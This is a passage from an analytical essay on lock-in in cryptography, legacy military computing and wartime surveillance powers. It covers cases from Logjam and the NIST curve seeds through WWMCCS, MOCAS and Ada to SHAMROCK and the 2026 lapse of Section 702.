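A second attack, Logjam, followed in May 2015. It exploited export-grade versions of Diffie–Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret over an open line. Both start from a public prime *p* and a public number *g*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g*ᵃ is divided by *p*, and the other does the same with *b*. Each can then work out the remainder for *g*ᵃᵇ, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper has to recover *a* or *b*, which is impractical if *p* is large enough, but export-grade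 primes had only 512 bits.

Most of the calculation depends only on the prime, so after spending a week on one prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute. They found that 8.4% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime. Unlike FREAK, the attack did not rely on a browser bug, because the flaw was in the protocol, the rules that both computers followed.

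Under the working test, most of these servers were not locked in. An operator could usually remove the weak options by changing a line of configuration, and many did so soon after the attacks became public. The options had stayed for so long because nobody had a reason to check for them. This case is the reverse of rules lock-in, because the government had changed its rules while the technology shaped by the old rules remained.

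### The elliptic-curve seeds

In 2000 NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. An elliptic curve here has the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by a large prime. Users who choose the same curve can check each other's signatures, so a standard has to specify *a*, *b* and the prime.

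NIST's curves came with long numbers called seeds. Anyone could run a seed through a hash function, which turns an input into a fixed-length number and is impractical to reverse, and derive *b* from the result. This was supposed to show that nobody had chosen the curve for a secret weakness. But according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. If the agency knew of a rare kind of weak curve, it could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve.

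Critics had some grounds for suspicion. As Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, the NSA did insert a backdoor, a hidden way to break the encryption, in another standard, a method for generating random numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST standardised it in 2006, advised users to stop using it within days of press reports in September 2013, and removed it from the draft of its revised standard in April 2014. NIST retired it much faster than DES, and one likely reason is that a random number generator does not have to match anything at the other end of the line, so each user could switch without waiting for others. Even so, Juniper Networks found in 2015 that an intruder had exploited a version of it in the company's firewalls.

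The suspected curves stayed in use for decades. Some developers avoided them by using Curve25519, designed by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein. The makers of messaging apps could do this easily because they supplied the software at both ends. Websites had to use signatures that every browser and certificate company accepted, and federal agencies had to use methods that NIST had approved. NIST did not approve signatures based on Bernstein's curve until 2023.

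In October 2026, Anthropic researchers used the company's AI model, Claude, to help trace the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the time on the computer's clock. The usual story had been that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, made them from a joke phrase asking for a pay rise. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a prize for the answer, wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same results. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) gives the seed for P-256, one of the best-known curves, as the 1,842nd candidate from a clock reading of 16 August 1997.

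This leaves very little room for a backdoor. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, so if the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had about 2³⁰ choices. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a method of planting a weakness that needed 2⁷⁰, roughly a trillion times as many. About half of the seeds that met the known conditions never appeared in the standard, for reasons that remain unexplained, but Valsorda's figure of 16 curves allows generously for that.

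Under the working test, anyone who distrusted the curves but had to use them was locked in. Staying with the curves now appears to have done them no harm, but for more than 25 years they could not be sure of this, because the people who could have explained the seeds had forgotten the explanation or never written it down. Valsorda now prefers NIST's curves to Bernstein's, but says NIST's are about to be retired.

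### Ciphers designed to be swapped

Engineers can shorten the lag through cryptographic agility, which means keeping the cipher separate from the rest of a system so that an update can replace it. There is good evidence from the web that this helps. In 2013 researchers published a serious attack on RC4, a cipher that then protected about half of encrypted web traffic. The main browser makers had all dropped it by the end of 2016.

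The web moved even faster with SHA-1, the hash function behind the NIST seeds. Researchers had known since 2005 that it was weaker than its designers intended. In January 2017, Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting website certificates that relied on it. The first public demonstration of two different files with the same SHA-1 hash came a month later. NIST has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1, almost fourteen years after that demonstration.

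Agility only partly explains how the web retires old ciphers. A handful of companies make nearly all web browsers and update them automatically, so when they drop a cipher, websites have to follow or lose visitors. An army can also order a cipher dropped, but a radio in an aircraft or a chip in a missile may need a workshop visit and a new security approval before its cipher changes.

FREAK and Logjam also show a danger in agility, since both attacks worked by interfering with the choice of cipher. Protocol designers responded by removing old options as well as adding new ones. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol that secures the web, dropped RC4, triple DES and the export-grade modes. Its designers then ran into another installed base, the firewalls and other equipment between browser and server. This equipment sometimes blocked connections that looked unfamiliar, so the designers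 made the new protocol look like the previous version.

### The move to quantum-resistant ciphers

Governments are now trying to replace a family of ciphers before anyone breaks them. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography by running an algorithm, published by the mathematician Peter Shor in 1994, that solves the problems they rely on. An enemy can also record messages today and read them once such a machine exists. If a message sent in 2034 must stay secret for 25 years, its cipher has to hold until 2059. The deadline for changing ciphers is therefore well before the first suitable quantum computer.

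A 2022 presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for removing as much of the risk from quantum computers as feasible from US government systems. Under an NSA plan published the same year, new equipment for national security systems should generally support quantum-resistant ciphers from 1 January 2027. In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed discouraging the weaker forms of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, such as RSA with 2,048-bit keys, after 2030 and forbidding both entirely after 2035. The White House estimated in 2024 that the change would cost the federal government about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. That figure excludes national security systems, so military and intelligence agencies face further costs. Officials expected a substantial part of the money to go on replacing equipment whose ciphers cannot be updated.

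Progress toward quantum-resistant encryption depends heavily on the kind of system. NIST issued its first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024. By late October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's traffic, used quantum-resistant methods to agree on keys. Browser makers and a few large networks had achieved this mostly through software updates. In January 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed types of product, such as cloud services and web software, that agencies could already buy with the new methods included.

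Signatures are moving to quantum-resistant algorithms more slowly. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of NIST's main quantum-resistant signature takes 2,420. The larger size is awkward for small devices and for web connections that carry several signatures. The change is also less urgent, because an attacker needs a quantum computer at the time of the forgery, and recording old traffic does not help.

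NIST is still looking for better signature schemes, and some candidates have failed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, which had reached the third round of NIST's contest. According to Anthropic, the attack halves the scheme's effective key size. Halving a 128-bit key to 64 bits, for example, would make a search 2⁶⁴ times shorter. No system in use depended on HAWK, so none had to be replaced. In 2022, researchers broke another NIST candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, after several years of public examination.

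These failures make early adoption risky, but waiting is also risky because messages recorded now could be decrypted later. Many engineers therefore combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. This requires some extra computing and data, but it lets an organisation start using the new method before it fully trusts the mathematics. It also keeps the old cipher in every device for longer, and someone will eventually have to remove it.

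## Military computers and software that could not be replaced

For many military computer systems, the program itself is the only complete account of what the system does, so engineers have to work that out before they can replace it. A public cipher such as DES, by contrast, has a written definition, so a programmer who has never seen the old equipment can write a new version that works with it.

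Software becomes harder to replace over the years. Programmers write it for a particular machine, especially when they use assembly language, whose instructions are specific to one type of processor. Then other offices start to rely on its output. If a payroll program reads a file from a personnel program, any new personnel program has to produce that file in the same format, including oddities the payroll programmers have learned to allow for. The original programmers retire, and their successors change the code without updating the documentation, until nobody knows why some of it is there.

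The changeover itself adds to the cost of switching. A headquarters that sends orders to nuclear forces needs a replacement that works on its first day, so it usually has to run the old and new systems together until people trust the new one. This requires two sets of equipment and enough trained staff to operate both.

### SAGE

In the 1950s the US Air Force built SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Radars sent their readings over telephone lines to computers, which combined them into a picture of the sky and helped operators direct fighters towards intruders. MITRE, an organisation that grew out of the project, says in its history *SAGE* that work began in 1951 and the system was fully deployed in 1963. By then it had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centres and three combat centres, and had cost more than the Manhattan Project.

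By 1963 bombers were no longer the main threat. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, almost a year before the first SAGE centre began operating. SAGE could not stop missiles, and its centres stood above ground, where missiles could destroy them before any bombers arrived. In 1960 the Pentagon cancelled a plan for underground centres with transistor computers, which left the existing vacuum-tube machines without a successor. The air force closed many of the centres during the 1960s, but the last of the computers ran until 1983.

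The air force would surely not have chosen vacuum tubes again in 1975. It still needed something like SAGE, because the Soviet Union kept its bombers and somebody had to identify unknown aircraft. But air defence had become a lower priority, so a better system would have brought only a modest gain. When the gain from replacing a system is modest, a fairly small switching cost can keep the old one running for a long time.

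### The Honeywell command computers

The Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) was meant to give the president and senior commanders warning of attack, information about their forces and a means of sending orders. In the 1960s it consisted of nearly 160 different computer systems at 81 locations, according to *Worldwide Military Command and Control System*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent five urgent messages telling an intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, to move further from the coast. None arrived for more than 13 hours. By then Israeli forces had attacked the ship, apparently by mistake, and killed 34 Americans. After several failures of this kind, the Pentagon tightened central control and equipped its command centres with one make of computer.

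The Defense Department chose the Honeywell 6000 series. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned in December 1970 that the planned purchase ignored newer technology. GAO's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (1980) reports that the department went ahead anyway. Under a contract dated 15 October 1971, Honeywell installed 35 systems at 27 sites, according to GAO.

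The machines and their software were built for batch processing, in which a computer works through a queue of jobs and delivers the results at the end. That suits a monthly fuel account, but a commander in a crisis wants immediate answers. The North American Air Defense Command concluded that the planned computers would be inadequate for its work, but the Joint Chiefs' programme included the command anyway. GAO (1981) found that the command had been right.

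In December 1979 GAO told Congress that the Pentagon had spent about $1 billion on the system's computing with little improvement, and was requesting more than $140 million a year. The department called the report inaccurate and misleading. Honeywell mostly agreed with the report and added that the military version of its operating system was more than five years behind its current software. The Pentagon had heavily modified the commercial version and then failed to keep up with later updates. Honeywell offered to alter the machines and update the software, but GAO objected that this would mean choosing Honeywell again without considering other suppliers.

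The Department of Defense's *Modernization of the WWMCCS Information System* (1981) shows how much the department would have had to replace. The system had 83 Honeywell processors at 26 sites, running about 8 million lines of system software. Most of this software came from Honeywell, and the government did not own the rights to it, which limited the changes it could make. The commands had also written their own programs, including 2.5 million lines at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based nuclear missiles. Programs that individual sites had written were generally poorly documented. Some of the standard programs dated from the 1960s, and programmers had simply converted them from earlier machines.

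Meanwhile, use of the system grew. The number of terminals had doubled since 1976, to about 1,500, and almost all users said they would struggle to do their jobs without the system. So the Pentagon had supplier lock-in, through Honeywell's software, and was acquiring capability lock-in as well. It considered and rejected three ways to replace the machines directly.

| Option | Main attraction | Why the department rejected it |
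|---|---|---|
| Newer Honeywell machines | Existing software would still run | No competition, and many of the old faults would remain |
| Another company's machines, imitating Honeywell's | Existing software would run, and companies could compete | Legal questions about Honeywell's designs, and little experience with imitation |
| An entirely new system | Modern equipment, bought competitively | High cost of converting the software, and a very disruptive changeover |

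The department decided instead to divide the work among smaller linked computers and replace the old system in phases. It estimated the cost at $1.0–1.3 billion and warned that this could grow by several hundred million dollars if it had underestimated the amount of software to convert. One condition was that the change not interrupt daily operations.

The department spent about $155 million improving the old system while it planned the new one. By the time it was due to place a $500 million order for new computers, the reasons for the order had weakened. GAO's *Command and Control* (1988) found that the upgrades would correct six of the seven faults that had justified replacement. No computer then on sale would correct the seventh, which was that only people with top-secret clearance could use a machine while it was processing top-secret data. GAO advised the department to postpone the order,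 and the department agreed. In 1979, GAO had wanted Congress to withhold money for upgrading the old machines.

The upgrades raised the value of staying, V(old) in the working test, so the gain from changing shrank while the switching cost remained. Staying in 1988 was probably the right decision, even though the 1971 purchase had been a poor one. That purchase also looks like what Liebowitz and Margolis call a remediable error, since GAO had pointed out the problem before the department signed the contract.

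The Pentagon ended the modernisation programme in 1992. According to FAS, the old system had performed flawlessly in the 1991 Gulf War, but users could not easily enter or retrieve information, and programmers could not change the software quickly. Route Fifty's *DOD gets ready to abandon old WWMCCS* (1995) reported that the old system's eventual replacement, the Global Command and Control System, ran on ordinary commercial workstations and servers from companies such as Sun Microsystems.

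Even after the Pentagon changed over to the new system in the summer of 1996, it kept 20 Honeywell mainframes running as a backup for an indefinite period, according to GCN (1996). Nextgov's *GCCS misses July deadline* (1996) put the cost of maintaining the old system at about $84 million a year, or roughly $7 million a month. The Pentagon shut down the old network on 30 August 1996, almost 25 years after it signed the Honeywell contract.

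### Floppy disks in the nuclear command network

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System carries emergency messages to American nuclear forces. In 2016 it was still running on an IBM Series/1, a computer introduced in 1976, and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. GAO found that spare parts were hard to get. A Pentagon spokeswoman said the system remained in use because "it still works", according to WGBH's *U.S. Nuclear System Relies On Outdated Technology Such As Floppy Disks* (2016).

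The Pentagon planned to replace the disk drives by the end of 2017. The air force replaced them in June 2019, about a year and a half late (Insinna, 2019, *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system...*), and moved the data to solid-state storage. An air force spokesman confirmed that the rest of the system stayed in service (*Update complete*, 2019).

Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, who commanded the squadron responsible, defended the old equipment in The Washington Times (2019): "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." An IP address identifies a device on the internet or a similar network, and a computer without such a connection is hard to attack remotely. But this is a better argument for isolation than for keeping a computer from 1976, because engineers could build a new isolated system from modern parts.

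The air force may well have been locked in to the computer, but it could replace the storage without replacing the computer, because the new storage only had to hold the same data and return it on request. To replace the message-handling software, engineers would have to show that the new software works correctly in a nuclear crisis, and they have no real crisis in which to test it.

### MOCAS

The Pentagon pays many of its contractors through a program called Mechanization of Contract Administration Services, or MOCAS. According to a 2008 issue of the DCMA Communicator, the magazine of the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), planners from the army, navy and air force had established it fifty years earlier. Its managers have tried to retire it more than once. DCMA acknowledges that people have called it "interim, moribund, and even dead and buried" at various times.

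GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) describes a Defense Department contract system that it dates to 1964. GAO withholds the system's name for security reasons, but it is almost certainly MOCAS. The system has 13,322 users. Its programs are written in assembly language and COBOL, a business language from around 1960, and the experts who maintain them are over 60 on average. In March 2000 the department announced that it would retire the system in October 2002, but it missed that date because the technology then available could not handle the system's complex functions. It made another plan in 2015 but never funded it, and by 2025 it had no current plan.

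The equipment is modern, and GAO found none older than two years. Mainframe makers design new machines to run old programs, so an agency can keep replacing the hardware while the software gets harder to maintain. There is little sign of supplier lock-in, since seven companies compete to maintain the same old program. They won places on a ten-year support contract worth up to $142 million, according to GovConWire's *7 Companies Land Spots on $142M Defense Contract Administration System Support IDIQ*.

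According to GAO, modernising it would cost $60–90 million and save between $870,000 and $2.6 million a year. The savings would take between about 23 years and more than a century to repay the cost, which helps explain why nobody has replaced it. The better reasons to modernise are the risks of keeping the current system, which has security flaws that the department cannot fix, and the people who understand it are nearing retirement. Officials told GAO that the money had always gone to higher priorities.

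Defence agencies keep connecting other systems to MOCAS. According to DCMA, an analysis tool that one of its employees first wrote in 2016 draws on MOCAS data. DFAS, the Pentagon's finance service, is arranging for MOCAS to calculate what the government owes on certain navy contracts and send the result to the navy's newer accounting system. These connections are useful, but any replacement for MOCAS would have to reproduce them.

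The department is now testing tools that automatically translate the old code into a modern language. If they work, replacing the old program could cost considerably less. Somebody would still have to check that the new program pays every contractor the same amount as the old one, and investigate any differences.

MOCAS is an extreme case. GAO picked it as one of the 11 federal systems most in need of modernisation, out of 69 that agencies had nominated. The 11 are between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising 28 of the 65 systems they nominated in 2019, but only three of the ten that GAO considered worst. The Defense Department had nominated three of the 65 and had finished all but MOCAS.

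### Ada

A large institution can also try to prevent such problems by making everyone use the same technology. In the 1970s the Pentagon's contractors wrote software in hundreds of programming languages and dialects, and many programs were hard for anyone but their authors to maintain. The Pentagon therefore commissioned its own language, Ada. With a single language, programmers could move between projects and the Pentagon could support one set of tools.

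The programming language Ada became a military standard in 1983. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a draft directive made it the single common language for mission-critical software, and supporting papers named WWMCCS among the systems covered. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) records that the Department of Defense required Ada for new software from 1987.

Software Engineering News, announcing the council's study, reported that few people used Ada outside military and other safety-critical work, and that the department enforced its Ada requirement unevenly. Contractors also resented the requirement. Keller, writing in the trade press in 1997, reported complaints that officials were "shoving Ada down our throats". Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible for the department's computing, ended the requirement on 29 April 1997 with a memorandum,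 *Use of the Ada Programming Language*.

Programming languages have strong increasing returns, because a popular language attracts textbooks, tools and trained graduates, which attract more users. When the Pentagon bought a large share of the world's computers, its orders alone might have been enough to start this process. Gwinn (1997), a defence engineer writing in an online discussion, estimated that the Pentagon's share had fallen from 30% to perhaps 3%, and wrote that it had lost "the power of command" as a result. His figures are rough, but the share did fall, because civilian demand grew much faster than military demand.

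Lockheed Martin wrote most of the software for the F-22 fighter in Ada, but for the later F-35 it relied mainly on C and C++, partly because more programmers knew them, which made hiring easier. Ada did survive in aircraft, railway signalling and air traffic control, where errors can kill people and customers will pay for a language that helps prevent them.

### OSI and TCP/IP

The Pentagon's other failed standard concerned protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data. In the 1970s its research agency, ARPA, paid for the development of TCP/IP, the protocols the internet now uses. The department made them a military standard and moved its ARPANET to them in January 1983. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Department of Defense*, the department also paid companies and universities to write versions for popular operating systems.

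Many governments and computer makers preferred a rival family of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection or OSI, which international standards bodies were still developing. The Pentagon and the National Bureau of Standards asked the National Research Council to compare the two families. Its committee examined one protocol from each and reported in February 1985 that it had found few functional differences. It advised the Pentagon to adopt the OSI protocol immediately alongside its own and eventually to use only OSI. Donald Latham, the assistant secretary responsible, accepted the aim but pointed out that companies did not yet sell OSI products.

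TCP/IP spread quickly while the department waited. The network had 235 host computers in May 1982, 1,961 in October 1985 and 56,000 in October 1988. In 1987 a marketing manager at one networking firm said of the rival protocols, "At the OSI side there's no product." By then more than 140 companies were selling or developing TCP/IP products.

The government still adopted an OSI standard for federal agencies in February 1989 and made it compulsory for new network purchases from August 1990, according to *GOSIP Overview*, a NASA guide. But the rule applied only to purchases, so agencies could buy OSI software and keep using TCP/IP. In *GOSIP & compliance* (2022), an exchange on a mailing list about internet history, a participant named Andy was sure that one compliance plan "just went on a shelf somewhere". NIST later confirmed that the government had removed the requirement.

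The same department had changed protocols successfully in 1983. It then controlled the ARPANET, which had only a few hundred hosts, and could refuse to carry traffic that used the old protocol. By 1990 most of the people it needed to persuade were outside its control and already had a working network. The department itself had paid for much of that network's early lead. Arthur's model predicts this pattern, in which a modest early order can decide which technology prevails and a much larger effort later cannot change the outcome.

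Lock-in probably did little harm here. If the committee was right that the two families worked about equally well, the case was close to what Liebowitz and Margolis call first-degree path dependence.

### Buying from a fast commercial market

AI companies sell mainly to civilian customers, so a defence ministry that buys from them is in much the same position as the Pentagon was with programming languages in 1997. It can ask for special features but is unlikely to set industry standards. If it insists on its own way of connecting software to AI models, it may end up maintaining that method alone.

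A large civilian market also helps the military buyer, because other customers keep alternatives in production. The Pentagon had no such market in 1960, when it cancelled the successor to the SAGE computers. In the 1990s it could replace the Honeywell machines with equipment that banks and universities also bought.

A commercial product can also lock in a military buyer that modifies it heavily. The Pentagon became dependent on the Honeywell 6000, a commercial computer, by altering its operating system, writing millions of lines of code around it and falling behind the version that other customers used. An armed force could repeat this with AI by adapting a model for secret networks, building its planning tools around the way that model responds and then putting off updates because each one requires new security tests. Moving to another model would then mean retesting all those tools, since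 two models can answer the same request differently.

Delaying replacement is more expensive when the market changes quickly. In 1981 the Pentagon expected the Honeywell machines to disappear from commercial use within 10 to 15 years, whereas AI companies often withdraw a model after a year or two. A ministry that keeps up with the market has to pay for retesting each time, but its staff stay practised at switching. If it keeps an old model instead, it avoids that expense for a while, but the change it eventually has to make becomes larger.

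The parts around the model, including the stored data, the connections to other software and the rented computing, may last much longer than the model itself. The US Navy already depends heavily on a commercial cloud provider. Rules that require an open architecture, meaning published connections between components, can help keep these parts separable. Experience with MOCAS suggests that such rules work best if engineers apply them to a system before others start to depend on it.

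## Wartime interception powers that became permanent

In emergencies, governments have often granted intelligence agencies the power to collect messages, or simply assumed that power, and kept it long afterwards. This is rules lock-in, because the legal power can stay the same even if an agency replaces every computer it uses to process the messages. Agencies usually come to depend on the messages as well.

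An emergency gives a government a justification for reading private messages, which people would otherwise refuse to allow. Interception works best when its targets do not know about it, so the government keeps it secret, and people who would object do not hear of it. Meanwhile, the intelligence agency trains analysts and builds equipment to handle the messages, and senior officials get used to reading the results. If the interception becomes public years later, legislators have to decide whether to keep a working programme whose users say they need it. They may write a law that permits what the agency already does.

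### Higgs's ratchet

The best-known general version of this argument is in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), where the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government grows during wars and depressions and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would otherwise have been. Suppose an agency would have grown from 100 staff to 150 without a war. If it employs 1,000 people during the war and settles at 300 afterwards, this ratchet effect accounts for the extra 150. Higgs cared more about government authority than about staff or spending. An emergency power leaves behind laws, offices and precedents, and a public that has become used to it.

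Critics point out that much of the growth in government came in peacetime, through pensions and health care. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule also object to applying the ratchet to civil liberties. They argue that its supporters rarely explain why powers would only expand, and that American governments have given up many emergency measures after wars. A power may also survive because the emergency taught people that it was useful. If that is the usual reason, agencies should be willing to drop powers that stop being useful, and sometimes they have.

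### The Black Chamber

The United States closed its main codebreaking office, the Cipher Bureau or "Black Chamber", in 1929. The bureau grew out of an army section formed in 1917, and after the First World War its head, Herbert Yardley, persuaded the State and War Departments to keep funding it. Its first peacetime budget was $100,000 a year, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Signal Corps Takes Control of Cryptography and Cryptanalysis*. Defense Media Network's *NSA Eavesdropping* reports that it cost less than $350,000 over a decade and delivered more than 45,000 decrypted messages. During the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, American negotiators could read the instructions that other governments were sending to their delegates.

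By 1929 there was little of the bureau left to close. Officials had cut its budget year after year to $25,000 and its staff to six, according to *SRH 149*, a declassified history of American codebreaking. It did no research or training and intercepted no messages itself. Henry Stimson, the new secretary of state, disapproved of reading other people's mail and withdrew the State Department's money. That was nearly all the money the bureau had, according to NSA's *Herbert Hoover, the Black Chamber, and Food*.

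Secrecy made the Black Chamber easier to close because it left the programme with few defenders, although secrecy usually protects programmes from opponents. According to an NSA account of Yardley's career, the government had paid the staff from confidential funds, so they had no civil service status or right to be rehired. They left with three months' pay.

The army kept the work going. According to NSA's *Pre-1952 Historical Timeline*, it decided on 10 May 1929 to form a Signal Intelligence Service under the cryptologist William Friedman, more than five months before the bureau closed on 31 October. Friedman received Yardley's files and began hiring in April 1930. The new service was supposed to write the army's own codes and train codebreakers for a future war. But according to another NSA history, the training produced useful intelligence almost as a by-product, and producing intelligence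 eventually became the service's main work.

The State Department therefore gave up codebreaking, but the government as a whole barely interrupted the work. Stimson became secretary of war in 1940 and supervised the army that now employed Friedman's codebreakers. The episode fits Higgs's argument fairly well, since a wartime activity shrank almost to nothing but left enough behind for the army to rebuild it.

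### SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, military censors read international telegrams and passed useful ones to intelligence officers. In August 1945, as the war ended, the Signal Security Agency, which had grown out of Friedman's service, sent officers to ask the three main American cable companies to keep supplying telegrams. The arrangement became Project SHAMROCK, which lasted until 1975.

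The best account comes from the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976. ITT refused at first. Western Union agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled the arrangement illegal, and the officers then went back to ITT, which gave in. RCA joined too. The companies had legal reasons to hesitate, because the Communications Act of 1934 restricted the disclosure of messages and their own lawyers had advised against taking part.

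The cable companies wanted legal protection for giving telegrams to the government, but got only spoken promises. In December 1947 James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, told executives of ITT and RCA that their help was essential and that the government would protect them from prosecution while the current attorney general stayed in office. He admitted that he could not bind his successors. The administration tried to have the law relaxed in 1948, but the bill never reached a vote. Louis Johnson, who replaced Forrestal, repeated the assurance in May 1949. The Church Committee found no later occasion on which the companies questioned the arrangement. They do not seem to have asked what the government would do with the telegrams, whereas AI companies now try to limit military use through written terms.

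The NSA took over the project after its creation in 1952. Couriers collected copies of the telegrams on paper and film and, from the 1960s, also on magnetic tape, which a computer could search for names. Other agencies gave the NSA lists of people to watch, including Americans who opposed the Vietnam War or campaigned for civil rights, and by 1973 these lists had covered more than a thousand Americans. Better technology for sorting messages had turned an arrangement for reading foreign governments' telegrams into a way to watch American citizens, without anyone having to ask the companies for anything new.

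In the project's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended the project on 15 May 1975, while congressional investigators were asking questions. The committee's chairman, Frank Church, described it publicly that November over the Ford administration's objections.

SHAMROCK is weak evidence of lock-in, even though it lasted so long. The NSA ended it within months once a senior official had to defend it, and with little visible disruption. It had probably survived, much like the export-grade ciphers on web servers, because nobody with the authority to remove it had a reason to examine it.

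Congress responded by restricting the practice. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, created a secret court and generally required the government to show the court probable cause that a target was a foreign power or its agent. But the law applied mainly to interception inside the United States. It did not restrict most of the NSA's work abroad, including the sharing of intercepted messages under the 1946 agreement with Britain.

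### From a secret programme to Section 702

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect some communications inside the United States without the court orders that FISA required. The programme, code-named Stellarwind, covered the contents of international calls and emails and records of who had contacted whom. The New York Times revealed part of it in December 2005. By then the administration had begun moving the programme under the FISA court's authority, and by early 2007 the court had approved versions of all the main parts.

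After the court took a narrower view of the government's powers in 2007, Congress passed a temporary law, the Protect America Act. It lapsed in February 2008, and in July Congress replaced it with a longer law containing Section 702, which codified parts of Stellarwind (Government Executive, 2026). The same law shielded telephone companies from lawsuits over the help they had already given, the kind of protection Forrestal could only promise.

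Supporters of Section 702 argue instead that Congress was correcting an unintended effect of changing technology. In 1978 satellites carried many international calls, and the NSA could often intercept these without a court order. By the 2000s much of the traffic ran through cables and computers in the United States, so the agency needed individual orders even when both people were foreigners abroad. This change explains why Congress wanted a new law, but not why the law followed the secret programme so closely.

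Under Section 702 the court approves general procedures rather than individual targets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write these procedures, which cover choosing foreign targets abroad, handling Americans' information and searching what the agencies collect. The court can approve them for up to a year. The government then directs companies to hand over the targets' communications, including messages to and from Americans. FBI agents can search for those messages without a warrant, and most of the argument about the law concerns these searches.

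Congress renewed the power for several years at a time in 2012 and 2018. In December 2023 it extended the power by four months through an $886 billion defence bill (The Record, *Debate over US surveillance powers pushed into 2024*, 2023). The next renewal, in April 2024, was for only two years. It contained 56 changes intended to answer criticism, according to CyberScoop, but it also widened the range of businesses that the government could compel to help. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, called that expansion "radical" in testimony to Congress and urged legislators to reverse it.

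### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described this as probably the first meaningful lapse, because the Senate had missed the 2024 deadline only briefly.

Congress missed the deadline to extend Section 702 because of two disputes. Members of both parties wanted agents to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages, and this disagreement had limited Congress to short extensions that spring. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte had the job. On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program*.

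The lapse had little immediate effect. The government lost the power to seek a new yearly approval from the court, but existing orders and directives remain in force until they expire. The court had approved the latest procedures on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, just over nine months after the law expired. The Brennan Center, which wants the law reformed, made this point before the lapse in *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). Companies must still comply or face fines of at least $250,000 a day, and they keep their protection from lawsuits.

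A month later, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that nobody had yet tested this reading in court. In a close precedent, Yahoo refused to obey a directive issued under the Protect America Act when the act lapsed in 2008, and the court ordered the company to comply. According to the Brennan Center, Congress has since strengthened the wording. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) quotes Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, who told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", although he thought it irresponsible for Congress to accept any risk it could avoid. In the same article, Goitein also calls the danger limited.

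Without a new law, the government will generally need a separate court order, supported by probable cause, for each target from March 2027. It now collects the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year under Section 702, while the court has recently approved only a few hundred individual orders annually. Many of those foreigners would not qualify as agents of a foreign power. Two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order would return part of the programme to presidential authority, under which it began in 2001.

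Congress did not hurry to act. By mid-July the House was waiting for the Senate, and Trump had said he would not approve a renewal without an unrelated election bill. Representative Derrick Van Orden described the programme as "sort of dark, it's not really dark", and Roll Call attributes part of the lost urgency to continuing collection.

Interest in renewing the law revived after Democrats won both houses in the November elections. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, also wanted to renew the law before then. On 12 November a coalition of 27 groups asked congressional leaders to keep renewal out of the defence bill, as Demand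 Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) records. Congress had not renewed the law by 20 November. That day, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Senator Ron Wyden and other opponents were demanding major reforms before any renewal.

### The telephone-records programme

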